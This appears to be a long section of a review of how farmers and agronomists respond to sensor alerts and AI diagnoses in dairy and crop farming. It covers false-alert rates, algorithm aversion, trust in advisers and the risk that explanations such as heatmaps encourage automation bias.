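The largest record of what farmers thought of individual alerts comes from four commercial dairy farms in Kentucky. Eckelkamp and Bewley (2020), in *On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology*, followed 1,171 cows there from October 2015 to October 2016. The earlier observation that farmers can believe an alarm without examining the cow comes from the same study. Each cow wore a leg tag that measured steps and lying time and a collar that measured eating time. The system raised an alert when any of the three fell at least 30% below the cow's own average for the previous ten days. Farmers received a daily list of alerts and sorted them into three categories: believed and checked, believed but not checked, and doubted and not checked.

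Over the year the system raised 24,012 alerts. Producers doubted only 8% of them. They believed 55% but checked the cow for just 21%, all of which were among the alerts they believed. They never sorted the remaining alerts. *Producer perception of precision dairy monitoring technology health alerts*, an earlier conference abstract by Eckelkamp and Bewley based on a slightly larger count, gave the figures for each farm.

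| Farm | Alerts | Believed and checked | Believed, not checked | Doubted | Never sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,626 | 2% | 42% | 4% | 52% |
| 2 | 6,028 | 7% | 45% | 10% | 38% |
| 3 | 5,628 | 28% | 32% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 6,745 | 44% | 17% | 1% | 38% |

Producers believed four in five of the alerts that they sorted but did not check. The producer on Farm 3 doubted the most alerts but checked the second most, while the one on Farm 1 doubted very few and checked almost none. If disbelief were the main reason for inaction, the farm with the most doubt should have checked the fewest. Four farms are too few to establish a pattern, but Farm 1 shows that a farmer can ignore nearly all alerts without disbelieving them. *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare*, a review, cites the 21% as a sign that farmers have little confidence in these systems, but the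 8% makes that hard to accept.

Eckelkamp and Bewley used "believed" to mean only that the producer thought the change in behaviour was real. A cow can eat 30% less than usual and still be healthy. The producers' reasons for not checking included hoof trimming, veterinary checks and a change in the weather, all of which can alter a cow's behaviour without making her ill. Producers also skipped checks because they thought the change was too small to worry about or because they had no time. So a producer could believe the reading and still doubt that the cow was sick, and the three categories did not separate that doubt from a lack of time.

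The producers had grounds for doubting the alerts. In *Precision dairy technology-generated health alert accuracy and disease prediction*, Eckelkamp and Bewley compared alerts from the same year on the four farms with the diseases that the producers and the lead researcher recorded. Sensitivity was between 13% and 48%, depending on the disease and the number of days allowed between it and the alert, and specificity was between 91% and 97%. The best balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At those specificities, a farm would get three to nine false alerts a day for every 100 healthy cows.

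Machine learning on the same data raised sensitivity to between 67% and 90%, but specificity ranged from 42% to 87%. Even at 87%, the farm would get 13 false alerts a day for every 100 healthy cows. Such a model would catch more disease but also send an overloaded producer more alerts, so on this view the producer could easily reject more of them.

Like GEA's conductivity rule, the Kentucky rule needed no separate explanation, since anyone can follow "she ate at least 30% less than her average for the last ten days". The producers presumably saw which behaviour had changed, because they were more likely to believe and check alerts for eating time, activity or several behaviours at once. They still left most alerts unchecked on all four farms. A rule that was easy to understand was not enough to get most alerts checked, but the study had no group with an opaque rule, so it can't show whether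 clarity helped a little.

Producers were, however, more likely to believe an alert and visit the cow on days with 20 alerts or fewer, on weekdays, and when the cow had calved recently. The number of alerts and the day of the week affect how much time the producer has, and recent calving raises the chance that the cow is ill, because many diseases strike in the weeks after birth. Both explanations fit the rule at the start of this section. The review *Precision Livestock Farming* reports that producers tended to ignore alarms for cows they did not expect to have problems, which is a drawback because those are the cows a farmer can learn the most about from a sensor.

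Over the year, producers also became more likely to ignore alerts completely. This could be due to weariness or to experience. For example, a producer who has checked fifty healthy cows after lying-time alerts has reason to trust those alerts less. A weary producer ignores good alerts along with bad ones, while an experienced one mostly ignores the bad.

### How well the details separate true alerts from false ones

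Explanations could still help if the details behind an alert showed which cows were worth a visit. In *Discriminating between true-positive and false-positive clinical mastitis alerts from automatic milking systems*, Steeneveld, van der Gaag and colleagues (2010) measured how well such details separate true alerts from false ones. Between October 2007 and October 2009, they collected 11,156 mastitis alerts from four Lely milking robots on a Dutch research farm, of which only 159 (1.4%) were true.

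For each alert they had two kinds of information. The alert details came from the robot: how high the conductivity was, whether conductivity or colour or both had triggered the alert, how far the milk yield had fallen short of expectation, and how often the cow had been on the list in recent days. The cow records covered her age, stage of lactation, cell counts and earlier mastitis. Steeneveld and colleagues combined them in a naive Bayesian network, a simple model that treats each detail as separate evidence:

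odds that an alert is true = (true alerts ÷ false alerts) × ratio for the first detail × ratio for the second × …

The ratio for a detail is the share of true alerts that have it divided by the share of false alerts that have it. The starting odds that an alert was true were 159 to 10,997, or about 1 to 69. Conductivity and colour had both triggered 38% of the true alerts and 8% of the false ones, a ratio of 5.1. The ratio was 5.2 for a yield more than 40% below expectation and 2.2 for very high conductivity. Multiplying the starting odds by these ratios gives a cow with all three details odds of 59 to 69, a probability of about 46%. The same method gives about one in 400 for a cow with a conductivity alert alone and a normal yield. The true range is probably narrower, because these details overlap and the formula treats them as independent.

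No single detail in the alerts reliably separated true ones from false ones. Even among alerts with a yield drop of more than 40%, 93% were false. A farmer who checked only cows with very high conductivity would have missed 55% of the true alerts, and one who checked only cows new to the list would have missed half of them.

The researchers built the network on two thirds of the cows and tested it on the rest. They measured how often it gave a randomly chosen true alert a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, where guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.62 with cow records alone, 0.75 with alert details alone, and 0.78 with both. The gain from adding cow records to alert details was small enough to be due to chance. More complex networks did no better.

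The next table shows how the version with both kinds of information would have affected someone working through the list. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| True alerts kept | False alerts remaining | Alerts to check per true one |
|---|---|---|
| 52 (all) | 3,636 | 71 |
| 50 | 2,527 | 52 |
| 47 | 2,363 | 51 |
| 42 | 1,568 | 38 |

Giving up five of the 52 true alerts removes 35% of the false ones, but the farmer still gets about 50 alerts for each clinical case. An explanation based on the same readings adds no new information. A farmer who weighed every explanation perfectly might match the network, but would still find most of the remaining alerts false.

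The absolute numbers are worse than they would be on an ordinary farm. Steeneveld and colleagues counted every milking separately and accepted only the last alert before a diagnosis as true. Staff checked only about 40% of the alerts, so some real cases were probably recorded as false. Buma, who examined every listed cow, found one clinical case in 11 alerts. The percentage reductions are the better guide, but they also come from one unusual herd, and Steeneveld and colleagues warned against using the model unchanged elsewhere.

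Their result on cell counts is the most awkward one for explanations. Cows with a recent count above 500,000 accounted for 30% of the true alerts and 24% of the false ones, a difference that could easily be chance. An explanation such as "This cow had a high cell count last month" would therefore have done little to help a farmer tell them apart, even though a high count sounds like a good reason to suspect mastitis. As in Bavaria, the robot had probably flagged many cows with subclinical mastitis, so a history of high counts was common throughout the list and did little to show which cows had become visibly ill. Kamphuis (2010), in *Making sense of sensor data*, likewise found that adding cow records to a sensor model did not improve detection, but adding a sensor that measured cell count in the milk did. For manufacturers, this favours improving the readings over explaining the old ones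 more fully.

Bausewein and colleagues nevertheless recommend that farmers make more use of monthly milk tests. A history of high counts can explain why a cow without visible mastitis is on the list, which may be useful even if the history doesn't identify clinical cases.

### What farmers ask for

Farmers' stated preferences for mastitis alerts mostly support this view. Mollenhorst, Rijkaart and Hogeveen (2012), in *Mastitis alert preferences of farmers milking with automatic milking systems*, used adaptive conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people compare products that differ in several features and software chooses each question based on earlier answers. Respondents have to make trade-offs that they could avoid in an ordinary questionnaire. According to Bausewein and colleagues' summary of the results, farmers wanted few false alerts, prompt alerts, and some grading by severity.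 Grading adds information about how soon to act, but it need not explain why the system raised the alert.

In the 2021 survey of Bavarian farmers with milking robots, 68% were very satisfied with how their robot detected clinical mastitis. Nearly half also thought it raised too many false alerts (the paper gives both 44% and 48%). Farmers could hold both views because they can judge false alerts far better than missed cases. They discover a false alert when they check the cow and find her healthy, but they may never learn of a case the robot missed.

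These farmers reported little trouble understanding the system. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their understanding of the displayed data at 4.1 and their ability to use it at 4.4. They gave the lowest score, 3.2, to the training they had received from the manufacturers. Farmers can understand the figures on a screen without knowing how the software combines them, and people tend to rate themselves generously. But if these farmers rejected alerts because the system was opaque, their scores would probably be lower.

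Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem with dairy sensors in general. Repeated false alarms cause stress, erode trust and lead farmers to ignore alerts, so a system that did well in trials can fail on a commercial farm. They advise makers to limit alerts to events a farmer can act on, to sort them into priority tiers or show the system's confidence level, and to publish the number of false alerts to expect per 100 cows per day. One system they cite, which detects coughing in calf pens, had a sensitivity of 50.3% and a specificity of 99.2%. Lee and colleagues consider it useful because an alert gives the farmer good reason to check the pen. It would miss about half the cases, so the farmer would still have to watch the calves.

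Sani and colleagues add that accurate alerts are not enough. They want the farmer's screen to combine the sensor data with the treatment options and the expected economic value of each. But when a sensor detects disease earlier than any farm worker could, nobody may yet know how to treat it at that stage, and veterinarians would first have to develop treatments.

The main data on how farmers respond to alerts are at least ten years old, and the technology has changed since. In 2021, 38% of the Bavarian farms had a cell-count sensor, and the farmers who had one rated its reading the most helpful for deciding whether to check a cow. But the Bavarian warning lists show that false alerts are still common.

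Two newer studies give weaker evidence on inspection than Buma's, because neither recorded the farmers' choices and then examined every cow on the alert list. In the Bavarian survey, 53% of farmers reported often checking a newly flagged cow within 12 hours, although the paper's summary gives 23%. Both figures are far above the 4% of alerts that Buma's farmers checked, but they are shares of farmers describing their habits, not shares of actual alerts. Most of the German farms that Pries and colleagues studied examined cows after an alert. They also had far fewer alerts than the Kentucky producers, whose systems raised about 16 per farm per day. This is what we would expect if the second view were right, although the German farms were probably keener than most.

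### Where reasons could still help farmers choose

Someone who holds the first view can reply that this sorting depends on reasons. Buma's farmers picked 15 of 421 alerts to check by using conductivity, yield and the cow's history on the list, which are the details an explanation would contain. Two thirds of their checks found a clinical case. If farmers already rely on such details, improving them might help farmers decide which alerts to check.

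The way farmers decide which cows to check could be improved. In a Dutch survey that Steeneveld and colleagues cite, 65% of farmers with milking robots had no explicit rule for deciding. Another 23% went by alert details and 12% by cow records. The Bavarian farmers were more deliberate, and about three quarters said the robot's data and the milk filter were very important to the decision. But combining four or five details for each cow is hard by eye, and in Steeneveld's network the combination matters much more than any single detail.

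A computer can also combine these details. Steeneveld and colleagues suggested attaching a probability to each alert, or hiding alerts below a threshold that the farmer sets. Either would let the farmer benefit from the details without reading them. A list with the most likely cases at the top would probably help a busy farmer more than a dozen short paragraphs in no particular order.

Reasons are more useful than a bare ranking when the farmer has information that the software lacks. The robot has no record of clots on the milk filter, so its ranking can't take them into account. A farmer who has just found clots and can see each cow's conductivity knows which cows to check first. Steeneveld's figures don't limit how well this sorting can work, because the network had no information about the filter. The Kentucky producers had similar knowledge when they dismissed alerts because of hoof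 trimming or the weather. If the list shows that a cow's eating time fell on Tuesday, and the trimmer came on Tuesday, the producer can safely reject the alert without leaving the office. The explanation is still useful in that case, because it makes the rejection quicker and better founded.

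## The view that farmers go by who vouches for a system and how it has performed

The third view is that farmers act on advice when they trust the person or company behind it, or when it has been right before, and that the reasoning matters little. A pig farmer quoted in *Social and ethical implications of data and technology use on farms* described an employee who can smell that pigs are about to fall ill. The farm immediately treats the pigs she points out. "It is never wrong", the farmer said, because pigs that they leave untreated are ill the next day. The farm relies on her record, although she offers no reasons that the farmer could check.

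If farmers judged alerts in the same way, a manufacturer would reduce rejection more by publishing the system's error rates or convincing local veterinarians than by explaining each alert.

### What human advice is worth to farmers

The best measurement of how much farmers prefer human advice comes from crop farming. Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers’ Intention to Use Decision Support Tools*, surveyed 250 German arable farmers about advice on spraying wheat against fungal diseases. They tested for *algorithm aversion*, a preference for human advice over an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs better.

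Each farmer compared two hypothetical sources of advice, a human adviser and an AI tool, which needed the same data and took the same time. The farmer saw a past success rate for each (85%, 90% or 95%), meaning how often its advice had left farmers financially better off than their usual practice. The farmer then used a slider to show what they would pay, and repeated the task twice with other rates.

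The researchers used the answers to estimate how the difference in price depends on the difference in success rate. At equal success rates, a farmer with no preference between the sources would pay the same for both, but an averse farmer would pay less for the tool. That gap is the discount the tool needs. The researchers can also estimate how much higher the tool's success rate must be before the farmer values it as much as the adviser. *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?* (2025), a later version of the study, puts the discount at 21% to 56%, and the required lead in success rate at 11% to 30% for most farmers. At those discounts, a farmer who would pay €100 for the adviser would pay between €44 and €79 for a tool with the same success rate.

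The discount is the more reliable of the two figures because many farmers compared sources with equal success rates. The largest lead any of them saw was 95% against 85%, so most of the range from 11% to 30% presumably comes from extrapolating beyond their actual answers. The top of the range is also unattainable, since even a perfect tool would be only 18% better than an adviser who is right 85% of the time.

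Neither source gave reasons, yet farmers would pay more for the adviser. This seems to support the third view, but there are other explanations. Farmers may have assumed they could ask an adviser for reasons. Massfeller and colleagues suspect that the hidden workings of AI tools are a main cause of farmers' aversion to them, but did not test this. Farmers who were more anxious about AI in general also offered less for the tool.

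The farmers' own experience may matter too. Most reported good to excellent experiences with their human adviser over the previous five years, and rather bad ones with earlier decision tools that did not use AI. A farmer whose last tool gave poor advice has reason to doubt a claimed success rate of 90%. Algorithm aversion in such a farmer would be a sensible response to a bad record, although Massfeller and colleagues call it a cognitive bias.

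No money changed hands in the experiment, and livestock farmers face a different choice. Nobody offers to watch every cow around the clock, so farmers who don't rely on mastitis alerts usually have to check the cows themselves.

### How a system earns a record

*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) reports an experiment that tracked how often people adopted investment advice as they gained experience with it. People advised by an algorithm, with no explanation, at first adopted its advice about as often as others adopted a human expert's (57.7% and 56%). By the seventh day, adoption was 16 percentage points higher for the algorithm. After the advice went wrong, adoption fell back to 54% for the algorithm and 56% for the human.

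People therefore came to rely more on unexplained advice while it did well, and one failure cancelled a week's increase in reliance. Farmers who checked every alert in the Bavarian herds would have kept finding failures, since most alerts were false. But a wasted walk to a cow is less serious than a bad investment, so each failure might reduce farmers' reliance less.

A system can build a track record faster on heat alerts than on mastitis alerts. A cow that isn't pregnant comes into heat about every three weeks, and staff can often see the same day whether the alert was right. Clinical mastitis is much rarer, and an early alert may come days before there is anything to see. This may partly explain why farmers value wearable monitors mostly for detecting heat. Kingshay, a British dairy consultancy, surveyed more than 60 farmers who use these monitors. They reported the clearest gains in fertility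 and only small ones in mastitis management, according to Farmers Weekly's *Wearable tech for cows*, which covered a 2026 presentation of the survey.

These farmers said effectiveness and reliability mattered most in choosing a system, followed by ease of use. They also strongly valued after-sales service, technical support and trust in the company, while cost was not their main concern. SmaXtec, which keeps how its mastitis alerts work secret, got a perfect score for support. These results fit the third view well. But 89% of the farmers would recommend their system, so the survey probably missed many who had given up on theirs. The criteria Farmers Weekly lists, such as accuracy, training and value for money, also don't include explanations, so the results can't show how farmers would have ranked explanations.

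Farmers can learn a system's record only by checking its alerts. Suppose one system's mastitis alerts are right 19% of the time, as in the DeLaval herds, and another's are right 39% of the time, as in the smaXtec study. Out of 20 checked alerts, a farmer would expect about four to be right with the first system and eight with the second. A farmer who called a system good if more than five were right would misjudge either one about one time in six by chance. Twenty checks are therefore enough for a rough judgment, but Buma's seven farmers had checked only 15 of their 421 alerts between them. A farmer who dismisses a system early may never find out that it has improved.

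Other farmers keep checking even when they rely on a system. For *Who cares for happy cows?* (2025), Tamminen, Högberg and colleagues held focus groups with ten Swedish dairy farmers and ten other people from the industry, including advisers and veterinarians. One farmer followed the system's lists completely but still double-checked by hand. Another went through an attention list every morning and then looked at the cows on it. Farmers like these keep updating their view of the system without needing to know how it works.

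### Who else sees the data

Trusting a company also means trusting it with the farm's data. Explaining an alert doesn't settle who owns the readings behind it or who else may see them.

The Swedish groups discussed an imaginary tool that would automatically assess a herd's welfare, and the participants scored who should have access to its data. Farmers scored highest and advisers second. Dairies, certification bodies and authorities scored lower, and consumers lowest. The farmers were keener than the other participants to share data with advisers, and less keen to share it with authorities. One said that advisers should of course "have access to everything", since you should have complete trust in the people you work with. Another said that county officials were supposed to help farmers but were "out looking for faults", which made farmers want to hide everything.

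These farmers feared that people who know nothing about cows would judge the figures out of context. Some saw possible benefits, such as better prices and less paperwork, but worried that sharing the figures would become compulsory and bring them nothing in return. Alerts could make the problem worse. If nobody checked a lame cow for four days after an alert, the stored alert would look bad in an inspection, and a clear explanation attached to it would make the neglect harder to excuse.

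Crop farmers have similar concerns. In the choice experiment *Farmers' Preference to Precision Agriculture Data Management*, farmers' willingness to sign a data contract depended partly on whether they kept ownership of their data and received privacy guarantees. In focus groups for *Factors influencing the adoption of AI-based technology in agriculture*, a thesis on a pest-detection app, farmers named data ownership, ease of use and higher net returns as top considerations. Half of the German dairy farmers surveyed by Girmay and colleagues also belonged to groups that wanted full information about how a company used their data.

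The advisers farmers trust also care about data. Maaz Gardezi of Virginia Tech led another choice experiment, in which more than 2,000 certified crop advisers in North America compared imaginary AI tools. The tools varied in cost, accuracy, spatial precision, the data they needed and who owned those data. According to the University of Vermont, whose researchers took part, cost and data ownership were among the strongest predictors of whether an adviser would adopt a tool. Advisers preferred tools that used satellite data and needed little manual input to more accurate ones that required a lot of data from the farm. They would give up some accuracy for convenience, which is some evidence against a version of the third view that rests on performance alone.

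These studies concern buying a system, signing a contract or sharing data. A farmer who distrusts the company might refuse the collars or stop using the system. It is less clear why worries about data would stop a farmer from checking a cow after an alert arrives.

### An officer's check in Ghana

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied Pezego, a phone app in Ghana for dealing with crop pests, in which an expert vouches for individual pieces of advice. A farmer reports the damage, a language model drafts advice, and a local extension officer (a government adviser to farmers) approves or edits the draft. The farmer can also call the officer from the app.

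Thirty-six smallholders in a region where maize is the main crop filled in a questionnaire after using the app. They strongly agreed with the statement that knowing an officer had checked their report made them trust the advice more. Li and colleagues conclude that this check is "the key driver of user trust", but farmers' agreement with a statement can't establish that. No comparison group received unchecked advice, and the farmers weren't asked whether seeing reasons would have raised their trust as much.

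The officers' actions are more informative about explanations. In training sessions they reviewed 135 drafts and made substantive changes to 19, or 14%. Li and colleagues also write that officers noticed mistakes in nearly half of cases, but in the questionnaire officers rated only how far they agreed that they had noticed some. Sixteen of the 19 changes concerned the choice or dose of pesticide. For example, officers added the names of brands sold in the region or gave an exact dilution for a knapsack sprayer. They could make such corrections using what they knew about local products and farming. The app also showed them the model's reasoning, but they would not have needed it to see that a dose was missing.

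The arrangement depends on officers having enough time. The 30 officers each supported about 1,480 farmers on average, though the number varied enormously. To save time, the app can reuse advice that an officer approved for an earlier report about the same crop, pest and growth stage. In a simulation of 1,240 reports, it reused advice for 60%. The officer's approval then shows that the advice suited a similar case, which is weaker evidence than a fresh look at this farmer's field.

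### Whether the expert needs the explanation

A veterinarian needs different information to vouch for a whole system than to vouch for a single alert. To recommend a system, a veterinarian mainly needs to know how often it is right on farms like the client's. Independent tests such as the Bavarian study provide this, and explanations of individual alerts add little. The farmer could then accept alerts on the veterinarian's word, without needing explanations either.

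Farmers and veterinarians both need evidence about the cow to confirm an individual alert. A veterinarian who hears over the phone only that a cow has a health alert can say little until someone adds that her rumination has fallen by a third, or that one quarter of her udder has high conductivity. Similarly, the North American crop advisers preferred tools that they could calibrate to local conditions, with recommendations that they could edit and verify in the field.

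Livestock alerts arrive too often for experts to confirm most of them. The Kentucky farms each received about 16 a day, and a farmer can usually reach a cow long before a veterinarian can. Farmers have to judge these alerts themselves, so a trusted outsider's approval can't replace information that helps them check the cow.

An outside expert is better suited to slower decisions, such as changing a ration or planning how to reduce lameness in a herd. The Swedish farmers wanted long-term help with such decisions from someone they trusted, who could turn a system's output into a plan for their own farm. One of the other participants doubted that an automatic assessment could determine what a farm should work on, because the system has no information about the rest of the farm or what motivates the people on it. An adviser needs to see the readings and the farm's records, which the farmers were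 willing to share.

Experts may also judge a system by their own needs. *Data recording and use of data tools for pig health management* (2025) surveyed 202 people in pig farming, mostly in Spain, about two mock tools, a dashboard that compared a farm's pig deaths with those on other farms and an alarm that went off when microphones picked up too much coughing. Both averaged 4 out of 5 for usefulness. In-house veterinarians, farm workers and integrators (companies that supply feed and veterinary services to contract farms) rated the cough alarm more useful than owners, managers and tenants did. The veterinarians were responsible for a median of about 25,900 pigs and the owners for about 4,500. A veterinarian who can't visit every pen has more use for a remote alarm than an owner who sees the pigs daily, so the owner has some reason to give the veterinarian's rating less weight.

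Few participants in the pig survey rejected either tool, and the reasons given slightly support each of the first three views. Of the 18 who did not find the dashboard useful, seven said it lacked context, such as what the pigs had died of. This fits the first view, since they wanted details they could check. Four relied on their own experience and were unwilling to enter data or use such a tool, and two doubted the data. Seventeen did not find the cough alarm useful, but ten of them gave no reason.

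Kiowa County Press' *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields* reports that agricultural retailers, whom farmers might ask about a system, trusted AI-generated recommendations even less than farmers did. If farmers wait for someone they trust to approve a system, manufacturers may have to convince people like these retailers first, and checkable evidence would probably help.

Even a willing expert helps only by catching errors. Li and colleagues counted 116 of the 135 Ghanaian drafts as correct based on the officers' own decisions. If an officer overlooked a wrong dose, the draft still counted as correct, and a farmer who trusted the officer's check would have had little reason to question it.

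## The view that persuasive explanations make experts accept wrong outputs

Farmers who act on more alerts don't necessarily make better decisions, because more of those alerts may be false. In the DeLaval herds in Bavaria, only 19% of alerts were right. If explanations increased the chance of accepting an alert by the same amount whether it was true or false, farmers would accept more than four extra false alerts for each extra true one. The fourth view is that this can easily happen, because an explanation can persuade people without helping them judge whether the output is right. A fall in rejections might then mean that experts are catching fewer of the system's mistakes.

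A false mastitis alert does little harm if the farmer examines the cow first. The greater danger is that a convincing explanation leads the farmer to treat her without an examination.

In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) use the title term for unintended harmful effects of explanations, as opposed to *dark patterns*, which designers create to trick users. In their main example, people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One displayed only unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each possible move was. People with a background in AI associated the numbers with logical thinking and expected to find a use for them later. Some people without that background thought the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand it. The participants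 only gave their impressions of the robots, so the study doesn't show that anyone would have followed a wrong decision.

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that poor explanations can lead to wrong decisions and make people less willing to use AI. A manufacturer that added poor explanations to its alerts could therefore lead some farmers to over-rely on the alerts and others to reject more of them.

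### A reason to stop checking

An expert who receives a diagnosis without an explanation can test it by looking at the plant or animal. If the diagnosis comes with an explanation that sounds right, the diagnosis seems right too, and looking seems unnecessary.

Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability*, describe how attributions, which list the inputs behind an output, can lead experts to accept wrong outputs. Inputs that match what the expert already suspects seem to confirm it, and when they don't match, the expert often finds it easier to explain the difference away than to reject the output. The listed inputs can also be sensible while the conclusion is wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects but calls the film terrible. Software that labelled this review positive could point to real praise. Similarly, a mastitis alert could point to a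 real rise in milk conductivity in a healthy cow.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, discuss a theory that treats over-reliance as a choice, in which people skip checking when the effort outweighs the loss they expect from a mistake. An explanation can make checking easier, for example by naming the quarter of the udder to examine, which should reduce over-reliance. It can also make a mistake seem so unlikely that checking isn't worth the effort, which should increase over-reliance.

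*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people don't check easily available evidence against the advice, from a strong form, in which they know of such evidence and follow the machine anyway. A farmer who treats a cow after an alert without checking her milk might show the weak form. A farmer who finds that the milk is normal but still treats her might show the strong form, unless the farmer has good reason to think the disease isn't visible yet.

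### Nine agronomists and a wrong diagnosis

The closest agricultural test of this view is a Portuguese master's thesis about plant diseases, *Design Principles for Explainable AI in Smart Farming* (Sequeira, 2025). Sequeira tested three ways of presenting a diagnosis with nine professionals, seven of them agronomists or agricultural engineers. They averaged 7.3 years in the field, and most dealt mainly with vineyards. Sequeira had hoped for about 20 participants.

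In online sessions of about 45 minutes, each participant uploaded photos of three leaves, one from a grapevine with black rot, one from a potato plant with late blight and one from an apple tree. The software gave one diagnosis with no explanation, one with a heatmap, which colours the parts of the photo that most influenced the model, and one with a photo of a similar leaf that the software had earlier identified as having the same disease. Sequeira varied the order of the formats and which leaf went with each format, and included some wrong diagnoses to see whether participants would reject them.

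| | Diagnosis alone | With a heatmap | With a similar past case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the decision (1–7) | 5.10 | 5.60 | 5.90 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.65 | 3.89 | 3.98 |
| Mental effort (1–9) | 2.78 | 2.89 | 2.56 |
| Participants who liked this format best | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Rejected the wrong diagnosis | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The heatmap results fit the fourth view. Participants were more confident and trusting with a heatmap than without one, but no better at spotting the mistake. A company that judged its explanations by users' trust would have counted the heatmap as an improvement.

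However, the study doesn't show that heatmaps made anyone accept a wrong diagnosis. Everyone who saw a wrong diagnosis without an explanation also accepted it, so heatmaps couldn't have raised the acceptance rate. The harm would have to come from the extra confidence, for example if a more confident agronomist sprayed without visiting the vineyard, but the study ended before that stage.

The numbers are also very small. Sequeira ran no significance tests and does not report how many people saw a wrong diagnosis in each format. If all nine did, 33% means three people, but if only three did, it means one. Suppose three people each caught the mistake with the past case and missed it with the heatmap. If the format made no difference, a split that one-sided, in either direction, would still happen one time in four among three people who each caught only one of two mistakes. Sequeira also writes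 that the study did not systematically measure how well participants detected errors.

In *From Explanation to Action*, Porfírio, Santos and Madeira (2026) conclude from a study of nine agronomists that heatmaps "risk reinforcing automation bias", while past cases seemed to support the agronomists' own way of looking at plants. Santos and Madeira supervised the thesis, so this appears to be the same study and is probably not independent confirmation.

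### Why the heatmap reassured without helping

A heatmap shows which part of the leaf influenced the model's diagnosis. On a diseased leaf, that part should be the damaged patch, and it could well be the same patch whether the diagnosis is correct or is another disease with similar damage. Seeing the patch highlighted reassures an agronomist that the model responded to something relevant, but gives little evidence that the diagnosis is correct. Steeneveld's mastitis network would have given such a detail a ratio close to 1, because the detail is about as common with wrong outputs as with right ones.

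The heatmap shows only how the software reached its diagnosis, and perhaps not accurately. One participant mistook it for a temperature map. Someone who reads it that way would think the colours measure the leaf and are separate evidence for the diagnosis.

If the software diagnoses black rot and shows a leaf from a past case, the agronomist can look for differences between the spots on the two leaves, using knowledge that the model may lack. Participants called this a complementary opinion. One said their trust in it depended on the quality of the example collection, and another wanted to see more examples.

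Even so, at least some participants who saw a past case accepted the wrong diagnosis, and past cases produced the highest average confidence of the three formats. The thesis does not report confidence separately for right and wrong diagnoses, so it is unclear whether the participants who missed the mistake felt more confident in their answer.

The agronomists were mainly interested in what to do next. "The disease has been identified, now what are we going to do?" one asked. Sequeira interprets this to mean that participants saw the diagnosis as the start of an investigation, but the agronomist who asked the question was also taking the diagnosis for granted. Five of the nine suggested adding a chatbot to answer questions such as how to treat the disease. Such a chatbot would be useful when the diagnosis was right, but it could also give a detailed plan for treating the wrong disease.

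### Rare diseases and high scores

Porfírio, Santos and Madeira (2026), in *Situational Vulnerability and Social Firewalls*, asked a focus group of four senior agronomists and nine students on digital agriculture projects when they would overrule such a system. A local partner in Portuguese viticulture recruited all the participants, none of whom had used explained AI outputs in their daily work. They discussed seven imaginary situations, so their answers show what they expect to do, which may differ from what they would do on a busy day.

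The agronomists were ready to overrule the system on familiar diseases. If it reported mildew with a heatmap and the vines looked healthy, one said, "I would say the explanation failed". They were more inclined to defer on a rare disease they had little experience with, and one admitted to "a higher tendency, perhaps, to trust the machine".

Fok and Weld argue that relying on an AI is appropriate when people can expect it to do better than they would, however the individual case turns out. By that standard, an agronomist who has never seen a rare disease may be right to follow the software. But developers probably have few training photos of a rare disease, so the software may be weakest on the same cases as the agronomist. The agronomist will also struggle to check an explanation in these cases without knowing what the disease should look like. A quarter of the German dairy farmers in Girmay's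 survey wanted reasons mainly where they felt less sure of themselves, which may be where they are least able to check those reasons.

In another scenario, the system diagnosed a pest with a confidence score of 95%, although an inspection of the plants had found no symptoms. Both agronomists and students said the score could make them doubt what they had seen. "Even having experience, I will doubt myself", one agronomist said. The moderators had asked whether the score would act "as an authority", which may have encouraged this answer. Porfírio and colleagues also caution against comparing this answer directly with the one about mildew, because both the problem and the type of explanation differed.

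Whether the agronomist should doubt the inspection depends on how often diagnoses with a 95% score are right. Suppose that 95% of them are, and that inspections miss one in ten real infestations but never report a pest that isn't there. After an inspection that finds nothing, the chance that the pest is present is still 66%, so some self-doubt is sensible. If only 19% of such diagnoses are right, as with the DeLaval alerts, the chance is about 2%, and the agronomist should trust the inspection. To tell these situations apart, the agronomist needs the system's actual success rate at that score, which an explanation of the individual diagnosis doesn't provide.

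Participants were more suspicious of fluent text. One student thought a language model was more likely to invent things the more articulate it had to be. The agronomists thought a short text might be enough for farmers, but wanted the underlying data for themselves. Porfírio and colleagues warn that a short text could hide uncertainty from the farmer, who bears the financial risk.

### Liability and random checks

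The agronomists' main reason to keep checking was that farmers would blame them for a mistake. One said that if the advice went wrong, "the farmer will scream at the machine and the machine does not care", but that farmers screaming at the agronomist was "a real risk". Porfírio and colleagues call this pressure a *social firewall*.

Fear of blame prevents some mistakes better than others. The participants expected more trouble from a missed disease than from a false alarm, because the farmer can see the damaged crop. An agronomist who worries mostly about missed diseases may accept a doubtful diagnosis and recommend spraying to be safe. A veterinarian advising a dairy farm might feel similar pressure to treat a cow after a false alert. The farmer answers to no client for the decision but pays for the drugs and loses the milk.

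The group also expected to recheck every alert in the first year and then become less careful if the system kept being right. The agronomists worried that younger colleagues who grew up with such tools might rely less on their own eyes. Some students did say they would tend to accept an explanation without verifying it.

One student proposed a remedy borrowed from factory quality control, in which someone would have to confirm in the field at least 15 of every 100 diagnoses and their explanations. Nobody has tested the student's figure of 15. Porfírio and colleagues suggest that the software could prompt these checks at random, including for routine diagnoses with high confidence scores.

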